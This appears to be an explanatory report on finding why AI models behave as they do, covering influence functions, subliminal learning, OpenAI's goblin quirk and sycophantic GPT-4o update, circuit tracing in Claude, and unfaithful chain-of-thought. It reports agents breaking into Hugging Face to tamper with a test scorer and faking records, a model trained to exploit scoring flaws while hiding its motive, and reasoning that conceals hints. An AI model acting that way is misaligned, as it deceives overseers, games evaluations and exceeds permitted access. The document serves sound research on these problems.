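Researchers can also try to calculate an example's effect instead of reading it. The direct way is to retrain the model without the example and see what changes, but doing this for millions of examples would mean training millions of models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function estimates how removing one training example would change one of the model's outputs:

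influence of *z* on *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *z* is the training example, *q* is the output someone wants to explain, and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L(*z*) lists how fast the error on *z* changes with each weight, and ∇L(*q*) does the same for *q*. The ᵀ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training error, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse, so multiplying by it is like dividing by the curvature. A positive result means the example made the model better at producing *q*.

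The network with a single weight makes the formula easier to follow. Suppose it has 101 training examples, all with an input of 1, and their correct outputs average 5. Training sets the weight to 5. One example has a correct output of 15, and we want to find its influence on a new case whose correct output is 7.

- The error on the new case is (5 − 7)² = 4, and its gradient is −4.
- The gradient of the error on the training example is −20.
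- The curvature is 2.

The influence is −4 × −20 ÷ 2 = 40. Dividing by the 101 examples gives a predicted rise in error of about 0.40 if the example is removed. Retraining without it would move the weight to 4.9 and raise the error from 4 to 4.41, a rise of 0.41, which is very close to the estimate.

H is hard to compute for a large model because it has a row and a column for every weight. With a billion weights, it would have a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, and some leave it out. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the method to large language models, with up to 52 billion weights. The method still took so much computation that they had to study models smaller than the assistant whose answers they wanted to explain. The patterns of influence changed with model size,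 so they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant.

The theory is also less reliable for large networks. The formula assumes that training has continued until no small change to the model's weights would reduce the error, but developers usually stop sooner. It also estimates the effect of only one example at a time. If a thousand documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from all of them together.

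Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more demanding test. They took a training set and removed all the sentences with a certain property, such as the grammatical agreement that makes "The boy hurt himself" correct and "The boy hurt herself" wrong. They trained one model with those sentences and another without, to check that the sentences had taught the model the rule. Then they tested whether three versions of the method could find those sentences. On average, the examples with high scores were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and what it had learned.

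Earlier tests were hard to interpret because they lacked this check. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time. In another study, a simple keyword search was better at finding text that stated a fact. The method may have failed, or the models may have learned the facts partly from text that never stated them.

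Influence scores can therefore suggest where to look, but an investigator still has to retrain a model to find out whether they are right. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in language models the scores sometimes correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove examples or give them more weight. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or roughly eight months on a single GPU. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem".

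### An elephant preference from random numbers

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026), Long and Paulo used influence scores to produce subliminal learning without a teacher. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on computer-generated lists of random numbers between 0 and 999 and estimated how far each number pushed it towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained a new copy on the same lists but ignored the error on the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants.

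The original model named the elephant 17% of the time, and the new copy named it 80% of the time. Ignoring the numbers that favoured elephants reduced the rate to almost zero, while ignoring numbers at random made little difference. The lists could not contain a message from a teacher model, because each number was random and the researchers chose only which ones to train on. The best numbers to leave out differed between models and even between training runs with different random settings. Long and Paulo call the research preliminary and do not know exactly why the method works.

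The scores were much less useful when the researchers calculated them on the original model. Ignoring the numbers those scores picked out raised the elephant rate only to between 25% and 28%. Useful scores required a model that had already trained on the lists, so they come too late for a developer deciding whether to train on those lists.

### A forecast that was right about the panda

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to provide a warning before any training. The paper, from February 2026, describes a method that needs only the original model and the training data:

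1. Run the model on the training examples and record its activations at the end of each one.
2. Average these activations.
3. Ask the model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and steer its answer by adding the average, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its activations.
4. Count how often it gives the answer in question.

The idea is that the average contains faint traces of whatever the data would teach, and that adding it makes those traces strong enough to affect the answers. Unlike the persona vectors described earlier, this method needs no examples of the trait, but someone still has to think to ask about pandas.

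The researchers used number lists for a preference for pandas and short answers to ordinary requests for three other preferences. They had removed any visible references. These are the results for the model Qwen3-14B:

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
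| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that 23.2% of answers would name the panda, and after training, 63.4% did. A keyword search gave 0% in every case. So did GPT-4o when the researchers asked it to judge the meaning of the examples, even though they had told it about subliminal learning. Both checks examined only the text, which contained no visible sign of the preference.

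The forecast for New York got even the direction of the change wrong. Training on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the fall may have come from fine-tuning in general, which the method does not imitate.

The errors varied in size and direction, so a developer could not correct the forecasts by raising them all by the same proportion. The forecast for Reagan was slightly lower than the one for pandas, although the real effect for Reagan was vastly larger. In a test on harmless instructions, the forecast was too high. The method predicted that the model would give unsafe answers to 52.1% of hostile prompts, but the rate after training was 44.9%.

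Part of the problem is that the method can't represent a very strong effect. In the Reagan test, raising the strength to 2 brought the rate to about 20%, but at 3 the model began to produce repetitive nonsense and the rate fell. No setting in that test came close to 98%. The size of a forecast therefore depends partly on how much interference it takes to break down the model's output.

The choice of strength also makes the published results look better than a developer should expect. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. Elsewhere they describe the chosen strength as the highest at which the model still wrote coherently, which a developer could find without training the model. But if "best" meant closest to the true answer, a developer couldn't choose it in advance. They also counted small shifts as zero, using a cut-off that varied between models and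 tasks, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms a developer would get with a cut-off fixed beforehand. Every example in the biased sets came from a biased source, whereas a real training set might contain only a few such examples.

A forecast that gets the direction of an effect right but its size wrong can still be useful if it leads to a further test. It would be a poor reason to approve a dataset, because the forecast could be 22% and the measured result 98%. But a developer could use it to choose which of many harmless-looking datasets to investigate, which the keyword and meaning checks could not help with. For the panda lists, the forecast on Qwen3-14B took about seven and a half minutes on one processor and fine-tuning took 42 minutes, so a developer would have time to follow up a warning by training a copy and measuring the effect.

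## ChatGPT's goblins and how OpenAI traced them

The researchers who trained models on number lists knew which preference to look for afterwards. OpenAI had to start with a behaviour and find its cause. In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often, which nobody at the company had intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how staff traced the habit to a reward signal. A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. That habit was far more harmful, and OpenAI's explanation of it was much less certain.

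### From a verbal tic to one personality

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

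A 175% rise means the word "goblin" appeared 2.75 times as often, but few individual users will notice such a rise in a rare enough word. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors, where one "little goblin" seemed harmless, and OpenAI's staff did not find the numbers especially alarming. Mentions rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time users noticed too. A second analysis found most of the mentions in one place.

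ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included an instruction to undercut pretension with playful language. According to OpenAI, Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Those shares mean that Nerdy mentioned goblins about 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

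| | Responses | Goblin mentions | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 200 | 80 |
| Everything else | 97,500 | 100 | 1.03 |

On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

OpenAI reasoned that if the model had picked up a general internet fashion, the goblins would have been more evenly spread. That is sensible, but the ratio alone doesn't show that training caused the quirk. OpenAI acknowledged that the prompt's request for playfulness partly explains it. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games, and so get more goblins in reply.

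### Comparing scores on the same task

The staff next addressed the second possibility. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared the scores of reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of outputs for the same task that contained neither word. Users' interests could not explain a difference in scores, because the task was the same.

One reward signal stood out, the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. For each dataset, the staff could calculate an uplift:

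uplift = average score with a creature word − average score without one

The uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. If the signal had neither favored nor penalized creatures, one would expect about half. The percentage shows that the signal usually favored creatures, but not how strongly. A small preference may have been enough, because reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly. Suppose one output in 1,000 mentions a goblin and each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.1. After 50 rounds, about one output in ten mentions a goblin.

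The comparison doesn't show whether the signal gave extra points for the creatures themselves or for a playful style in which creatures often appear. OpenAI could have tested this by changing "goblin" to "nuisance" in the same outputs and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. Either way, training would have produced more mentions of goblins, because it makes the whole of a high-scoring output more likely, including any words that didn't raise the score.

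### How the goblins left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without that prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the staff tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

This is compatible with the 78-fold gap. For example, if mentions rise from 2% to 8% of Nerdy outputs and from 0.025% to 0.1% of the others, both rates have quadrupled and the Nerdy rate is still 80 times higher. OpenAI concluded that the wider habit came from training the Nerdy personality. Behaviour trained in a narrow setting had spread, as it did in the models trained on insecure code.

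An independent experiment suggests that the spread was not inevitable. Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins, and one of their persona prompts was the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt. In one comparison, the trained models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the prompt used in training and in 0.4% under other prompts.

The result changed when the researchers first trained the model to mention goblins without a system prompt. After that step, goblins appeared in 46.4% of its answers under other prompts. Further goblin training under a persona raised that figure to 68%, so the effect of persona training was no longer confined to the persona. The experiment can't establish what happened at OpenAI, because it used fine-tuning on written examples rather than reinforcement learning, and its models were far smaller than ChatGPT's.

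However, OpenAI's account includes a step that could have put goblins into the default behaviour. Developers often fine-tune a model on a selection of its own outputs. If 20 out of 1,000 selected answers mention a goblin, fine-tuning teaches the model to produce goblins along with everything else in those answers. The model then mentions goblins more often, and some of those answers may enter the next set of examples, so the habit can grow without any reward specifically for goblins.

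OpenAI staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The variety suggests that the reward had encouraged something broader than one word.

### Why GPT-5.5 still talked about goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Removing a reward prevents further training on it, but does not undo what the model has already learned from the reward or from examples the reward influenced.

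GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The line made an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* noted that the line appeared twice. OpenAI later published a command that removes it.

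The public found this instruction before OpenAI had explained it, and people began testing the model themselves. For the LessWrong post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, one user asked several GPT models to name a creature beginning with G. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" in all 20 attempts, half of them with the Codex instructions. It also did not mention goblins in 20 answers about fantasy and adventure. The user took this as evidence that the training process was not the cause, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes led the model to mention goblins.

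OpenAI's explanation soon contradicted this, but the mistake was understandable. The goblins had been appearing in metaphors, and a model that uses them there won't necessarily name a goblin when someone asks for an animal. The samples were also small. If one answer in 200 contained a goblin, a tester who read 20 answers would have about a 10% chance of seeing one.

### A cause traced without reading the weights

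Part of OpenAI's account has outside support. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, published a plot of creature words in successive GPT models, which *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reproduced. Arena did not use the instruction against goblins, which could have hidden the habit. But the evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI alone, because nobody outside the company has the reward signal, the outputs it scored or the fine-tuning data. OpenAI had little reason to invent a story that blamed its own training, but it chose which figures to publish.

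OpenAI's explanation is still strong by the standards of this field. Each step narrowed the possible causes, and the comparison of scores on the same task is hard to explain any other way. The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused goblins to spread to ordinary conversations is weaker, because two rates that rise together may share another cause, such as goblins in the fine-tuning data. OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, which would be to train two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without it, and compare how often they mention goblins in ordinary conversations.

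The staff also did all this without examining the model's activations. They described the behaviour and traced its source, but didn't explain the computation that makes the model mention a goblin in a particular sentence. As a result, the staff can't tell whether the model had become slightly nerdier in every conversation or had picked up only the vocabulary. To find out, researchers could look for a feature that represents the Nerdy character, as others at OpenAI had done for the toxic persona, and check whether it becomes active before a goblin appears in an ordinary answer.

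OpenAI also doesn't say why the reward gave creatures higher scores. It doesn't describe how the signal worked, so the preference could have come from people who rated answers or from a model that graded them. The blogger who posts as slatestarcodex had guessed that a couple of human raters liked goblins and that training exaggerated their taste. Commenters under the LessWrong post pointed to old hacker humour, including a Unix manual that mentions "a gnome deep in the system". A model, including one used for grading, could have learned from such text that nerdy people write about small magical creatures. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested in public.

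### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, so they changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that, as well as flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retold a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote the affirmations celebrating hunger that the user asked for.

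OpenAI had run standard tests of the update's maths, coding, conversation and personality, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, though they also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The test measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used ChatGPT. They seemed to like the new version.

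None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and the A/B test was a poor substitute because people tend to like being flattered. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Those who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they trusted and preferred the assistants that gave it. Good scores on standard tests were not much reassurance either, because in another study in the review, training five models to sound warmer raised their error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points without lowering their standard test scores.

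Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", said that it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, these checks did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the users in the test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

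Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a more critical account in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because users of that version came back more often. The two accounts disagree about whether anyone named the problem before the launch, but in both, the user data outweighed the testers' judgement.

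### Working out where the flattery came from

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a more specific second statement, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, including new uses of memory and fresher data. The update had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

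An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. A user proposes a bad business plan, and the model produces one frank answer and one flattering one. Each answer's total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and the users' ratings.

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
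| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

When the ratings count for 20%, training makes the frank answer more likely. At 50%, it makes the flattering answer more likely, even though the main signal still scores the frank one higher by the same margin.

Earlier research makes this mechanism credible. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people often give higher ratings to answers that match their own views, and that optimising a model for such ratings can make it less truthful, as Wu and colleagues note. So OpenAI could have foreseen the risk, and it said it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

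The evidence that this mechanism caused the April problem is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". It knew what it had changed since the previous version, which narrowed the possible causes, but it published no experiment separating them. Separating the effects of three training changes would have required OpenAI to train up to eight versions of the model, whereas xAI could delete lines from Grok's instructions and try again immediately. The problem may also have begun before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who had had "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

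### Why the harmless habit was easier to trace

| | Goblins | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| How noticeable | Easy to miss in one answer; grew over several models | Obvious within days of the launch |
| Harm | Mostly an annoyance | Could reinforce delusions and encourage risky decisions |
| How to measure it | Search for the word | Judge whether the praise or agreement was justified |
| Published evidence of the cause | Reward scores and rates during training | A list of changes and a plausible mechanism |
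| Remedies | Retiring the Nerdy personality, changing later training and adding an instruction to Codex | A change to the system prompt, then a return to the previous model |

OpenAI traced the goblins more convincingly than the flattery, mainly because the word "goblin" is easy to count. A program can sort millions of outputs by whether they contain it, without interpreting them. No particular word identifies flattery. "Great idea" may be a fair response to one plan and a dangerous response to another, so, as Wu and colleagues argue, an evaluator has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

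The method that found the goblins could still work for flattery. Staff could collect questions in which the user is mistaken, separate the answers that agree from those that correct the mistake, and check which reward signals give the agreeable answers higher scores. They could do this before training on a new signal. It would take more work than searching for a word, because the answers would have to be labeled by people or models that don't favor flattery themselves.

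## How Claude adds two numbers and how it says it does

OpenAI's staff found out where the goblins came from without working out what ChatGPT computes when it mentions one. Researchers at Anthropic studied a model's computation directly, using questions simple enough to follow step by step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. Claude answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found that Claude had used a different one.

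### Two paths to 95

Claude's method splits the problem into two parts that run at the same time.

One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature, or recurring pattern of activity, responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60 and activates another feature for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude has in effect memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have.

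Claude then combines the two results. The points in this table are invented, but they show how the combination can give the right answer:

| Possible answer | Points from the rough path | Points from the last-digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 92 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 95 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 96 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 105 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

On its own, the rough path would point to 92, and the last-digit path would fit 85, 95 and 105 equally well. Claude doesn't need to carry a 1, because the rough estimate already puts the sum in the nineties.

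If Claude's rough estimate were too low, it could answer 85, since the last digit would still be 5. A teacher would probably conclude that Claude had forgotten to carry, which would give the same answer. As with Ashby's wheel and circuit, someone who saw only the questions and answers could easily credit Claude with the wrong method.

To find out what each feature did, the researchers gave Claude all 10,000 addition problems that use two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated it. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for one pair of last digits appears as a regular grid of dots.

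The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no visible sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude was about to write the year 1995. That is 1959, the year before the journal began, plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps to add numbers and doesn't only recognise arithmetic questions.

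### A more readable substitute for the model

The researchers could not read these steps from Claude's neurons, the individual units in each layer, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, set out in a companion paper. It has five main steps:

1. Train a substitute for part of the model. It learns to reproduce what the neurons compute, but uses features that are easier to interpret. The one for Claude had 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.
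2. Run a prompt through the model and the substitute, and record any difference between them as an error.
3. Calculate how much each active feature influenced later features and the answer, and draw the results as a graph.
4. Remove the weak influences and group features with similar meanings by hand.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

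The sparse autoencoder that OpenAI used to find the toxic persona describes a model's activations at one layer. The substitute also imitates the calculations that lead from one layer to the next, so researchers can use it to follow a sequence of steps.

The graph is called an attribution graph. Each line in it represents one feature's direct influence on another:

influence of A on B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

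In an invented example, the feature for 6 and 9 has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to the feature for sums ending in 5, so its influence is 2 × 1.5 = 3. A feature that responds to maths questions in general has a higher activity of 4 but a connection of only 0.1, so its influence is 0.4. The researchers would keep the line from the first feature and might remove the line from the second.

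The graph describes the substitute, which could get the right answer in a different way from Claude, so the last step is needed to check the graph against Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The change should have made little difference if Claude had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

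Some of these checks are weaker than they look. The researchers change a feature by holding part of the network at chosen values, which guarantees that some effects inside the network will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in Claude's answers.

### The prompts on which tracing failed

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement about prompts they chose themselves, so it doesn't measure how much of Claude they understand. The published examples are the successes, and even in those they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

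The substitute also leaves some of Claude's computation unexplained, because nobody can interpret the errors recorded in the second step. The method copies the results of attention, the part of the network that moves information between words, without explaining them. A graph can therefore show what Claude did with a piece of information but not why it attended to that information.

Claude's poetry shows how hard it can be to interpret missing evidence. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it started that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" instead, so it had been planning the rhyme. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may improvise the rest, or the substitute model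 may lack features for the words Claude plans.

### Why Claude described carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in the longer conversation where Claude also had to explain itself, in case it had added the numbers differently there. They found the same features for rough sizes and last digits.

The researchers think the mismatch arises because Claude learns to add and to explain addition separately. Training rewards correct sums, whatever method the weights use to produce them. Claude learns to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1, so its explanation is a good account of how a person would do the sum. Learning to imitate such text doesn't require the explanation to match Claude's own computation.

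That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped to produce it. A chain of thought comes first, and each new word can depend on what the model has already written. A model may therefore really use its written steps, much as a person uses paper for a long multiplication. Whether it does so varies from one question to the next, as Lindsey and colleagues found when they traced three chains of thought:

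| Problem | What Claude wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | It worked from the square root of 64 | It did |
| Find the cosine of 23,423 | It had used a calculator | No sign of any calculation |
| Find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, after a user suggests the answer is 4 | It had worked out that the cosine was 0.8 | It worked backwards from 4 ÷ 5 |

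Claude had no calculator, so the second account was false whatever the graph showed. Claude was probably guessing, though the researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed. The third account would have misled a reader more easily, because 0.8 is a believable cosine and the next step follows from it correctly. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's working changed to fit. In the square-root problem, Claude second-guessed itself somewhat after a wrong suggestion but still got the right answer.

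In the third case, the graph showed that the model had used the user's suggestion but not why Claude had paid attention to it.

### Hints that models use without admitting it

Tracing a chain of thought through the network takes a lot of work, and outsiders can't do it on a model whose weights are private. An easier test is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges its influence. Chua and Evans (2025) did this in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* with multiple-choice questions on factual subjects. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model changed its answer to D, they used another language model to judge whether the chain of thought had acknowledged the hint's influence. Merely repeating the professor's opinion didn't count.

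They tested three reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, and seven ordinary models that wrote out their reasoning when asked. The table gives the percentage of changed answers for which each model admitted the influence:

| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
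| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one answer, as in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it earlier | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "Are you sure?" from the user | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The reasoning models mentioned these influences in their chains of thought much more often than the ordinary models did, but they still left out most of them. The type of hint mattered as much as the model. DeepSeek-R1 usually mentioned the hint when it followed a professor's suggestion, but almost never when it gave way to a user's doubts, so a single percentage can't describe how accurately its reasoning reports what influenced it.

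These figures cover only cases where a hint changed the answer, so they are little evidence about the many questions the models answered without help. They may also slightly understate how often the models admitted a real influence, because a few of the unexplained changes may have had nothing to do with the hint. Hints typically changed 10–30% of the reasoning models' answers, but models also changed their answers 1–5% of the time for other reasons, such as small differences in wording.

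Chua and Evans suspected that training causes some of the concealment. Developers have usually trained ordinary models on scores for the whole response, including the reasoning, and a scorer may rate a confident argument above an admission that the model copied a professor's answer. They had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, and it strongly preferred the ones that hid the hint. DeepSeek-R1 was trained mainly with rewards for correct answers, which put less pressure on it to make its reasoning look good. The evidence is indirect because they had no access to the scorers the companies used.

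Later results suggest that whether models acknowledge a hint also depends on whether it is helpful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers that gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Someone who tested it only with harmful hints would conclude that it acknowledges almost all hints.

Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. Either argument might convince someone who read only that one, but something other than the arguments must have favoured "yes".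 Reasoning models still contradicted themselves in this way, though less often than ordinary models.

### When to believe a model's account of itself

These results give some reasons to believe a chain of thought in a particular case. One is that the answer changes when a researcher shortens the written reasoning or inserts a mistake, which means the model was probably using it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on that reasoning. Another reason is that the account correctly predicts what the model will do next. Claude's account of the square root implied that a user's wrong suggestion wouldn't change the answer, and it didn't.

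A model's explanation of how it reasoned calls for more caution when the model could easily have learned that explanation from people. Claude's account of carrying the 1 sounded right because millions of people have described addition that way. A strange or embarrassing admission is harder to explain as imitation, although models can imitate confessions too.

Training matters most. In another experiment that Lindsey and colleagues described, researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the scoring systems that companies use in training. They also penalised it for mentioning those flaws, so it kept its motives secret when asked. Inside the model, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they presented the same text without the conversation format. One of the supposed flaws was that the scoring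 systems gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

The researchers therefore learned something that asking the model would not have revealed. But they already knew about the hidden goal, and the substitute had learned its features from text that described the flaws. It would be harder to find a goal that nobody suspected.

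### What the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, investigators had to judge why models had acted, without having set the models' goal themselves. While OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI initially reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

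METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, added in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents wanted this information to trick the scorer or tamper with it.

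The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their chains of thought. About 700 agents had joined the attack. To study their motives, the investigators took the 100 that joined during the busiest hour and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, label the reasons each had written, with more than one label allowed per agent. Sol labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 as wanting shared resources or login details, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

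At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the most common labels, since 97 and 89 add up to 186. The difference between OpenAI's first account and METR's therefore depends on which motive was the main one. When Sol chose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warned that these motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

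METR acknowledged how uncertain this was. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they found that Sol made mistakes elsewhere in the analysis and often accepted an agent's view of events uncritically. Copies of Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. Some agents had also faked parts of their records, though METR found only small and obvious examples.

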